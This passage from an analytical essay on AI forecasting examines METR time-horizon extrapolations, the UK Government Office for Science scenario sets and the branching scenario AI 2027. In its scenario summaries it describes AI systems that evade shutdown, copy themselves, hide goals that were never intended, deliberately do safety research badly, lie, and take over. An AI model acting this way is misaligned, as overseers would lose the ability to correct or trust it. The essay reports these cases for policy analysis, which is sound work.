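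Evidence on this last dispute has grown since the OECD paper. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as without AI. That figure deserves little weight, given the trial in which developers misjudged their own speed. The benchmark result is stronger evidence, though it comes from one company and uses its own version of the index.

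This evidence supports the mechanism behind "Accelerates" more than the scenario itself. If a company doubles its pace once and then holds it, its progress continues at the new pace but no longer accelerates. Progress may have to speed up again to reach the scenario's end point by 2030.

### What a time horizon measures

Hobbs and colleagues put figures on each scenario by extrapolating time horizons, the measure of task length that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave AI systems the same tasks, and compared the results.

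For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the time t that a human needs. In its simplest form the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(T / t),

where T is the 50% horizon and b is a positive number that describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task takes a human exactly T, the right side is zero and p is one half. Shorter tasks have a higher chance of success and longer ones a lower chance.

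A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is also closer to a new hire than to an experienced employee, because the tasks come without the background knowledge that people build up in a job.

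The measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50% but only 26 minutes at 80%. Bengio and colleagues presumably mean a stricter standard than 50% when they write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier.

### From 137 minutes to 24 days

For "Progress Continues", Hobbs and colleagues assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. For software tasks they start from T₀ = 137 minutes, with a doubling time of d = 7 months. From October 2025, when their evidence ends, to June 2030 is m = 56 months, or eight doublings. So

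T = T₀ × 2^(m/d) = 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or about 585 hours.

Hobbs and colleagues print the result as 24 days. Since 585 divided by 24 is 24.4, these must be days of 24 hours. Their other figures confirm it. In "Stalls" the horizon doubles once, so the 741 minutes for science questions become 24.7 hours, which they print as one day. (In their text they give GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, but METR's figure was 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the 137 in their table.)

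METR counts the hours people spend working on a task, so 585 hours is 73 eight-hour working days, or nearly 15 weeks. Reading "24 days" as working days would underestimate the forecast threefold. If the "month" in the scenario's description means a working month of about 170 hours, the trend reaches it around May 2029, a year early. At an 80% success rate, however, the same calculation starts from 26 minutes and gives only 111 hours, less than three working weeks.

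Other kinds of task follow different trends. Horizons doubled about every three months for mathematics questions, every five months for navigating websites, and every 20 months for autonomous driving. Hobbs and colleagues had less data for these tasks than for software, so the 24-day figure should not be applied to everything AI might do.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

For "Progress Accelerates", Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling happens 10% faster than the one before. If this means that it takes 10% less time, the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

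d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10d. With d = 7, any number of doublings fits into 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon by August 2031.

"10% faster" could also mean that each doubling proceeds at 1.1 times the speed of the one before. The total would then be 11d, or 77 months, which is still finite. But the dates in the OECD paper fit the first reading better. Hobbs and colleagues write that "Accelerates" would arrive in 2037 with no speed-up, which implies about 20 doublings of seven months, and in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster. If each takes 30% less time than the last, 20 doublings take 23 months and end in September 2027. If each proceeds at 1.3 times the previous speed, they take 30 months and end in 2028.

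An infinite horizon has no practical meaning. No human can supply a completion time for an endless task, and researchers would run out of chips and electricity first. The result shows how sensitive the scenario is to a small assumption, which Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They assume the measure breaks down beyond one month, so they don't extrapolate further and write ">1 month" for anything longer. This is sensible, but their table therefore gives the same entry for a task of five working months and one of 50 working years.

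### Seven months or four

What it means for the trend to "continue" depends on the period used to measure the current rate. METR's researchers found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised figures of January 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (a doubling every 7.6 months).

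Rerunning the OECD calculation with these rates gives very different results for mid-2030. All the rows below start from 137 minutes in October 2025.

| Assumption | Doublings by June 2030 | Horizon in hours of human work | OECD entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls: one more doubling | 1 | 4.6 | 4 hours |
| Slows: 7 months, each doubling 30% longer | 4.6 | 57 | 2 days |
| Continues: 7 months | 8 | 585 | 24 days |
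| Continues: 4 months | 14 | 37,400 | none (would be >1 month) |
| Continues: 3.6 months | 15.6 | 110,000 | none (would be >1 month) |
| Accelerates: 7 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 15.3 | 90,000 | >1 month |

If the doubling time is four months instead of seven, "Continues" ends at nearly 19 years of full-time work, 64 times as many hours. If it is 3.6 months, "Continues" ends above "Accelerates", even though its doubling time stays constant. A steady four-month trend also passes the OECD's one-month ceiling in July 2028, eight months before "Accelerates" does.

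Two analysts with the same data could disagree about which scenario the world is in. An analyst who fits a single trend line from 2019 would see recent models rise above it and report acceleration, while one who fits a line from 2024 would see the models stay on it and report that progress continues. The recent rate seems the better guide to the next year because it reflects the methods developers use now. It is less certain as a guide to 2030 because it rests on fewer years of data and may depend on growth in reasoning training that cannot last. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

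### Readings since the OECD paper

By 2026, METR's tests could no longer reliably measure the best models. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The suite has too few very long tasks to show where a strong model begins to fail, so if a model completes nearly all of the tasks, its limit has to be extrapolated.

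METR published its next measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

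For November 2026, the OECD's assumptions give a horizon of 8 hours under "Continues" and 9 under "Accelerates", and "Stalls" never exceeds 5. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would not have reached 40 hours, about a working week, until March 2028. If the old and new measurements are comparable, AI is well ahead of all four OECD extrapolations on software tasks.

METR's time horizons may not be fully comparable with the horizon implied by the OECD's assumptions, because a horizon depends on how long people take to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not by itself explain a horizon nearly five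 times as long as the OECD's assumptions imply.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, but even small errors in it have a large effect over 56 months. If the doubling time were 10% shorter than seven months, the OECD's 24 days would become 45, and if it were 10% longer, they would become 15. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which he could not test.

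AI ability can improve unevenly even when the doubling time is constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth may have been easy to achieve, which is a reason for caution about any trend that includes it. There is less reason to doubt the growth since then, because recent models have long been past the easy range.

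The more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

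OpenAI's own figures support his view of the level of capability. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon on METR's suite.

The same figures give less support to Naam's claim of slower growth. In March the agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than the OECD's trend of doubling every seven months. Naam's slower growth is at 80% success, and agents may be improving faster at completing longer tasks some of the time than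 at completing them reliably.

None of this puts the world in "Progress Accelerates", which requires human-level scores on seven indicators, including creativity and metacognition. The software horizon is mostly evidence about solving problems whose answers someone can check. METR also tested judgement in its November update, by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hobbs and colleagues described this sort of imbalance in "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of "Stalls" in which systems get better at coding and mathematics while their other abilities do not improve.

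## From capabilities to outcomes for society

The OECD scenarios describe what AI systems might be able to do in 2030, but include little about who would own them, misuse them or lose work to them. The Government Office for Science treats capability as one of several uncertainties and combines these uncertainties into scenarios of the future. It did this in 2023 and 2026, each time choosing five scenarios from a much larger number of possible combinations. The range of outcomes that ministers see therefore depends heavily on how the office chose each set.

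### How 32 combinations became five

The office (GO-Science) built its first set of scenarios quickly to have it ready for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the procedure. Desk research and expert workshops produced a list of 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves and how much conflict there would be in the world. Staff grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which they judged both highly important and highly uncertain. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes.

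| Critical uncertainty (2023) | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and responds to requests under human oversight | Early human-level AI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Big technology companies own most systems and control access | Start-ups and open-source developers compete, and more people run their own models |
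| Safety | Safety methods lag behind AI, which runs some critical systems anyway | Safety methods keep pace, and people can interpret the models |
| Level and distribution of use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life, and the public dislikes it | AI plays a large part in daily life, and the public likes it |
| Geopolitical context | Countries withhold resources, and there is more conflict | Countries share resources and align their rules |

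Two values on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science concedes that such a binary choice is unrealistic, but needed it to reach a manageable number before restoring the detail. Each extreme also combines several claims. The grid paired heavy use with public approval, so it had no place for a world in which people use AI all day and resent it. GO-Science described something like that world in 2026.

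The office then tested each value against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left thirteen. Experts voted to find five that were diverse and interesting enough, and the writers developed them into full narratives with scores from 1 to 5.

| Score in the 2023 set | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
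|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No scenario scores above 3 on global cooperation, although half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. This difference reflects how the scenarios were selected and is little evidence of how likely cooperation is. The experts voted for scenarios that were varied and interesting, and GO-Science deliberately left out any largely favourable future because most of the experts it consulted thought that reaching one would require new policy.

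### Testing values in pairs

The office borrowed its test from general morphological analysis, a method the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s for problems with many interacting parts. An analyst lists the factors and the values each can take, then checks whether each value can occur together with each value of the other factors. If two values cannot, the analyst deletes every combination that contains both.

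The grid below applies the method to three of the 2023 uncertainties, using invented judgements. In this example, the analyst believes that only a few rich companies could ever build highly capable AI, and that nobody can keep a model safe once anyone is free to alter it.

| Can these occur together? | Controlled access | Open access | Less safe | More safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower capability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
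| Higher capability | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Controlled access | – | – | yes | yes |
| Open access | – | – | yes | **no** |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations. Ruling out open access to highly capable AI removes two of them, and ruling out safe open models also removes two. One combination (highly capable, open and safe) falls under both rules, so together they remove three and leave five: the four with controlled access, and the one in which AI is less capable, open and less safe.

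When every axis has two values, ruling out a pair of values from different axes removes a quarter of all combinations, or 8 of the 32 in the full 2023 grid. Ruling out two pairs would remove at most 16, so the office's experts must have ruled out at least three to get down to 13. They evidently accepted open access to highly capable AI, since the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario has the top score for both capability and open access. If they had shared the invented analyst's view, they would have excluded that scenario before the vote.

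Comparing pairs saves no work on a grid this small. Five two-valued axes have 40 pairs of values to check, but only 32 combinations. It does save work on larger grids. Six axes with five values each have 375 pairs of values, but 15,625 combinations.

Deciding which pairs are incompatible is much harder. The Government Office for Science's 2026 report lists values that tend to go together. Highly capable AI tends to go with concentrated access, because developing it takes vast amounts of data and computing power. Concentrated access tends to go with better security, because closed models have more safeguards. But highly capable AI also tends to go with worse security, because safety work lags behind.

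These tendencies cannot all hold at once. Highly capable AI would have to be closed, and therefore secure, but also insecure. Less capable AI would have to be open, and therefore insecure, but also secure. An analyst who ruled out every pair that went against a tendency would have no combinations left. Experts therefore have to keep some unusual futures and delete only the impossible ones, and careful people may disagree about which are impossible.

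### Six uncertainties, scored from 1 to 5

For the June 2026 scenarios, the office broadly kept its five uncertainties, renamed most of them, and added a sixth in response to peer reviewers. In 2023, it had treated AI's effect on jobs as part of the uncertainty about how widely people would use AI. Separating the two allows a scenario to combine heavy use with modest job losses.

| Critical uncertainty (2026) | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
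|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often escapes human control, and severe misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
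| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits | AI is everywhere in the economy and daily life, with a lot of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over AI leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but nations agree on shared standards |

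A score of 5 is good for security but bad for labour displacement, so adding up a scenario's scores would be meaningless. The scores are relative to the present and to what the office considers plausible by 2030. A 5 on security still includes some malicious use, and a 1 on capability still means that AI is substantially better than it was in 2026. The range therefore excludes a plateau in capability, which Bengio and colleagues had called plausible only four months earlier.

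The office describes updating the axes and rewriting the scenarios, but no second round of elimination and voting. Four of the five scenarios have predecessors in the 2023 set. For example, Slow Burn develops AI Disappoints, and Take-Off merges Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge with Unpredictable Advanced AI. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

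| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario headings in the Government Office for Science's report. Its chart descriptions sometimes differ from them by about a point, and Slow Burn scores 2 for access in an annex but 3 in its heading.

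None of the six axes measures inequality, loneliness or the quality of work. The office covers some of these in the narratives and suggests that policymakers develop them further. People could therefore fare very differently in two futures with identical scores.

### When progress slows

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, and the Government Office for Science describes their AI in nearly the same words. In both scenarios, AI systems write almost all code and outperform experts at cybersecurity by 2030. They still do badly at open-ended work, produce few new insights and fail to retain skills they learn after release.

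In Slow Burn this AI causes less disruption than people expected. The best results are in security, where defenders generally keep pace with attackers and new software has far fewer exploitable bugs. Job losses are mostly limited to junior, routine roles. But AI adds very little to economic growth, and many start-ups fail when the AI market falls in 2028. Hostile states use AI agents to argue persuasively with voters before elections, and many young people come to depend on AI companions for friendship and romance.

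In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best proprietary ones. Businesses adapt them very cheaply, productivity rises considerably, and countries such as the UK depend less on American companies. The harms are also much worse. Criminals and governments use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and hostile actors disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, copy themselves in vast numbers and evade attempts to shut them down. Companies in the most exposed sectors lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

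In the Open Frontier scenario, loss of control happens at the lowest capability score on the scale, although it is often discussed as a danger of superhuman AI. If this scenario is plausible, a government would be mistaken to stop preparing for loss of control because progress had slowed.

Access explains part of the difference between the two scenarios, but probably not all of it. It is easy to strip the safeguards from an open model and hard to monitor who has done so. In both scenarios, however, investors cut back, which holds back safety research, and the gap between open and closed models narrows. The office seems largely to assume that defenders keep up in one scenario and fall behind in the other, rather than derive this from anything else in the scenarios. Such an assumption is legitimate in a scenario, but someone who wanted to know how open models affect security would need other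 evidence.

Open Frontier is worse than Slow Burn in some respects, but it has faster growth and cheaper, more widely available AI. A small firm might well prefer it, while the manager of a power station would not.

### When progress continues

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both have a capability score of 3. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, can do most of what a remote worker does, and completes projects that would take an experienced human a month or longer. It contributes to major scientific advances, and many citizens get better healthcare.

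In Augmented Growth, this produces an economic boom. Around half of businesses adopt AI, about as fast as people took up smartphones in the 2010s. Most firms keep most of their staff and use AI to produce more, so unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as they did in the 2000s. The office thinks the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. But many workers lose skills and cannot do their jobs when the AI fails, and some lower-skilled work becomes more demanding and less rewarding. Allied countries have agreed on safety standards, but they have trouble confirming that others comply.

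In the Transformation Economy scenario, unemployment rises to recession levels. Only half of the people AI replaces find new work, often for less money, and entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors. Two American companies make the systems that most people use. The UK's economy grows more slowly even though its firms become much more productive, because unemployed people spend less and much of the profit goes abroad. These scenarios mainly describe the range of outcomes for the UK, and a company owner in California might consider the same future a success.

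The office gives several reasons why similar AI leads to such different results. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and practical difficulties keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, an AI system costs much less than a worker, and firms that fear losing to faster rivals accept the legal risks of adopting it. A shortage of computing power also limits automation in Augmented Growth. The shortage slows the spread of a useful technology but gives the labour market time to adjust. A government that built data centres as fast as possible might therefore speed up both growth and job losses.

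The scores for Augmented Growth, the good outcome, also leave out the people harmed by dangerous incidents on the way to 2030. Those incidents led to the improvements in technical safety and brought countries together.

These pairs of scenarios suggest that AI capability does not determine how people fare, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison of real countries would be, because the Government Office for Science wrote both scenarios in each pair. They show only that its staff and reviewers could find no obvious contradiction in the same AI leading to either result.

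### When progress takes off

Take-Off has the best science and the worst security of the five scenarios. From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and make decades' worth of discoveries in years. The economy grows as it did in the boom after the Second World War.

However, the leading system acquired goals during training that its developers did not intend, including resisting human control, and it hides them well. The US and China are in an arms race, so officials dismiss the warning signs and put the system in charge of critical infrastructure. Unemployment rises above recession levels, and the people who still have jobs approve AI recommendations they don't fully understand. In its outlook to 2040, the office says this could become an existential threat in the most extreme case.

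The economics of Take-Off are hard to reconcile with those of Transformation Economy. In both, AI replaces huge numbers of workers and only half of them find new jobs. In Transformation Economy, the workers' lost spending almost cancels out the gains from AI, whereas in Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep growth high. Take-Off also has larger productivity gains and more investment in the UK, which may explain the difference. But the office acknowledges major uncertainty about how automation affects growth and is still having the question modelled, so the growth figures are less certain than the precise narrative makes them seem.

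### The missing combination

Six axes with five values each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the office describes five of them. The small number is a weak objection by itself, because many combinations make no sense, many others differ by only a point, and no minister would read thousands of scenarios. The five scenarios also cover each axis well when it is taken separately, with at least one scoring 1 and at least one scoring 5.

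The scenarios leave larger gaps when we look at two axes together. Only Take-Off has a capability score above 3, so the set includes just one version of a world with very advanced AI, in which a few actors control access and most businesses use AI. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that high capability could also coexist with low adoption, for example if laws or public attitudes limited the use of AI, but no scenario describes this.

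The most important gap is that the set includes no future in which very advanced AI is well controlled or in which countries manage it together. Take-Off is the only scenario with very advanced AI, and it scores 1 on both security and cooperation. One scenario is weak evidence that people inevitably lose control once AI becomes capable enough, though a reader could easily conclude this from the scores. Security averages 3 in the two slow scenarios and 4.5 in the two where progress continues, then drops to 1 in Take-Off.

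When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, officials assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They could plan for fairly secure AI that matches an average person, or for uncontrolled AI that outperforms experts, but not for AI that diagnoses better than any consultant and can also be trusted. The department also extended each scenario further into the future, which may have filled some of the gap.

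The office has reasons to doubt that very advanced AI would be secure by 2030. Nobody knows a method that reliably makes AI systems do what their operators intend, and investment in making AI more capable may be over 100 times that in research on this problem. The office expects AI to reach human level in some dangerous fields, such as hacking, before anyone has a robust solution. These reasons suggest that AI is unlikely to be both very advanced and secure by 2030, but the office does not choose its scenarios by likelihood. It also says that existing safety methods may prove adequate, and that very capable AI could lead countries to cooperate.

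Take-Off itself goes against one of the tendencies the office describes. People usually adopt AI more slowly when they consider it insecure, yet adoption in Take-Off scores 4. The office explains this by supposing that the AI hides its faults and that governments are too hurried to look for them. A similar assumption could make secure, very advanced AI plausible. For example, a serious incident in 2027 could frighten the leading countries into common standards before AI overtakes the experts. Augmented Growth already includes most of these events.

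The 2023 set came closer to the missing combination, with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scoring 5 on capability and 4 on safety. GO-Science evidently did not treat high capability and high safety as incompatible. It cut the safety score to 1 when it turned this scenario into Take-Off, and says the new score reflects the themes more accurately. The old score was probably too high, since the 2023 scenario included a system that may have been too general for anyone to evaluate fully. Even so, the revision removed the only scenario that combined the highest capability score with a high safety score.

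The Government Office for Science anticipates this kind of criticism. It does not intend the scenarios to be exhaustive, expects the real future to combine elements of several, and says that more positive futures are possible "with the right intervention". It also encourages officials to test their plans against surprises, such as universal support for safety standards. An official could add that surprise to Take-Off and get something like the missing future.

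This is a fair answer to the complaint that the set is incomplete, since any set of five scenarios must be, but a less convincing explanation of why this combination is missing. The office leaves out new UK policy so that officials can test policies against the scenarios, but it does the same in Augmented Growth, which scores 5 on both security and cooperation. So by the office's own account, AI can be well controlled without new action by the UK.

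Well-controlled AI would not necessarily be good for the UK either. In a scenario where capability, security and labour displacement all score 5 and access scores 1, the AI does exactly what its owners want, but its owners are two foreign companies whose systems have replaced most office workers. A minister would need to know how to fund pensions when income tax receipts collapse, and what to offer two companies that need almost nothing from the UK. A plan to contain rogue AI would be little help with either problem.

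## Where policy enters a scenario

The Government Office for Science deliberately left new UK policy out of its scenarios. Other writers treat policy as one of several forces behind AI progress, as the point where a scenario splits in two, or as a way to reach a future they want. Each treatment suits a different question, so a minister who uses a scenario for the wrong question will be misled.

### Leaving policy out

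A policy-free scenario omits new action by the government that will use it, so that officials can add a policy and work out what changes. Suppose they want to test a retraining grant for office workers. In Transformation Economy, where unemployment reaches recession levels, the Government Office for Science expects new jobs mainly in work that needs manual skill, physical presence or human contact. A grant for coding courses would fail there, but one for care-work training might succeed. In Slow Burn, AI displaces few people, so either grant would do little and cost little. If the scenarios already included a retraining scheme, officials could not separate the effect of their grant from that of the scheme. CFG recommends the same kind of test to find policies that work across its own scenarios.

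The office leaves the government's response out of Transformation Economy, which makes the test possible but also makes the scenario a poor guide to what will happen. By 2030 in the scenario, AI has become the decisive political issue, with large crowds protesting and populist parties campaigning against it. Revenue from taxes on wages is falling while welfare spending rises. It is hard to believe that a British government would face all this without passing a law or changing a tax.

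UK intervention is also hard to define. The office excludes only the UK's intervention, so other governments still act in its scenarios. The US government uses a range of levers to control its leading AI companies, and export controls restrict the supply of computing power in Open Frontier. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on safety standards. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so it presumably agreed to them too. AI has also transformed public services in that scenario, so government must have bought that AI or at least allowed its use. The good security in Augmented Growth may therefore depend on UK action. The office could avoid this ambiguity by listing which UK laws and commitments it assumes will continue, and which kinds of new decision it has ruled out.

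### Harm "without government intervention"

One of the office's key findings is that AI could cause serious, potentially even existential harms "without government intervention". The office wrote five scenarios without UK intervention and none with it, so even if the finding is true, the scenarios don't show whether intervention would prevent or reduce the harms. Most readers will still take the finding to mean that intervention would help.

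The office says that AI could do significant harm even if its capabilities do not improve dramatically, through cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, systems outside human control, or people's dependence on AI. This part of the finding does not depend on the design of the scenarios, because it is based on evidence about AI that would be the same whatever the UK government did. We can therefore treat the possibility of serious harm as a result, to the extent that a set of plausible scenarios can have results. The suggestion that government intervention would make the difference is an assumption, at least within the scenarios.

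Take-Off, the scenario with the worst security, counts against a simple version of the finding. Governments are very active in it, but they are busy with the arms race between the US and China, and more intervention of that kind would make matters worse. It is also unclear how much the UK could do alone about a dangerous system built in the US.

A more useful finding would specify which government acts and what it does. The office could write a second version of Open Frontier in which UK law requires power stations and hospitals to meet a cybersecurity standard, and ask outside experts to compare it with the original. Their comparison would still be a judgement, but it would be about the effect of a policy.

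### One driver among several

In their OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues list regulation and policy among the factors that could change the pace and direction of AI progress, along with economic conditions, public opinion, the spread of AI, and the ownership of data and other inputs.

Policies that aren't about AI can still affect its pace. In Chile, a data centre project stopped temporarily over its water use. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to account for 20% of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030, after decades of stagnant demand there. An official who approves or refuses a new power line may therefore affect AI progress unintentionally. Geopolitical conflict could slow progress by cutting a country off from chips and skilled people, or speed it up by frightening the country's government into investing heavily in its own AI. Hobbs and colleagues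 say the direction and size of all these influences are uncertain.

Treating policy as a driver helps explain what might speed AI up or slow it down, and makes clear that new capabilities depend partly on human decisions. A government cannot use this approach to predict what a particular policy would do. Hobbs and colleagues do not attach a policy to each of their four scenarios, and they define the two lower ones by technical causes, such as existing methods reaching fundamental limits.

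Two countries in the same OECD scenario could have quite different options, depending on what was slowing AI progress. A shortage of electricity or a strict licensing law could slow it about as much as a shortage of ideas. A government could build power stations or repeal the law, but if current methods had reached their limits, it could do little except pay for research into new ones.

### A vote that splits the story

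A branching scenario splits into different endings at a stated decision. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, is the best-known example for AI. Its five authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They call the result their best guess, so it is a forecast as well as a scenario. They wrote the disastrous ending first, then returned to October 2027 in the story and wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

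In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its AI research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at this research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it work at about 50 times human speed. Training has rewarded Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at tasks and only a little for honesty, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. OpenBrain's researchers notice warning signs, but none is conclusive. For instance, copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when the researchers add random noise to their workings, as if the copies had been putting some effort into doing the work badly.

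A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In its summary, the AI Futures Project adds that the people deciding stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, if the committee carries on, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins over the committee's members and then most of the government. China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. Over the following years, the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a sham peace between their countries, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

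In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. This delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028, and people stay in control because several other things also go right:

- Investigators catch isolated copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts it down.
- Its replacement reasons in readable English, so people can monitor it, although it speeds up research only 20-fold instead of 70-fold.
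- The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to close five rival American projects. The rivals go along with this and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- Within about three months, researchers find a training method that gives AI systems the intended goals.
- The US and China avoid war, and China's AI, which has secretly turned against its makers, accepts a deal that favours the US.

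If each of these five things had an 80% chance of happening after the vote, independently of the others, all five would happen about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, but it illustrates how a decision can be necessary for a good outcome and still leave a bad one more likely. The AI Futures Project admits that its hopeful ending relies on luck and optimistic technical assumptions. It endorses the vote to slow down, but not many of the other choices in either ending.

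The hopeful ending is not clearly good either, because it leaves a small committee in control of a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee hands that power back to elected institutions or keeps it indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox describe the outcome as an irreversible concentration of power.

For the first two years, ordinary people could hardly tell which ending they were in. In both, AI takes people's jobs but manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced, new medicines arrive every week, and the US and China sign a popular treaty. If we judged the two futures in late 2029 by growth, health and peace, we would rate them about equally, even though one is much worse than it looks.

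A branching scenario is good for finding out who will make a decision, what they will know, and what will tempt them to decide badly. In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten people with a stake in the result has to act on ambiguous evidence. A government could prepare for such a decision now by settling who would sit on the committee and what evidence would require it to stop.

The scenario cannot measure how much the decision matters, because its authors chose the consequences. They also chose where the story splits, and an earlier point may have been the better opportunity. Two months before the vote, American diplomats ignore China's overtures about an arms control treaty. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the original assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and it no longer simply shuts down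 the misaligned Agent-4. With competitors that close, a vote inside one company would presumably have less effect on the outcome.

### Starting from the goal

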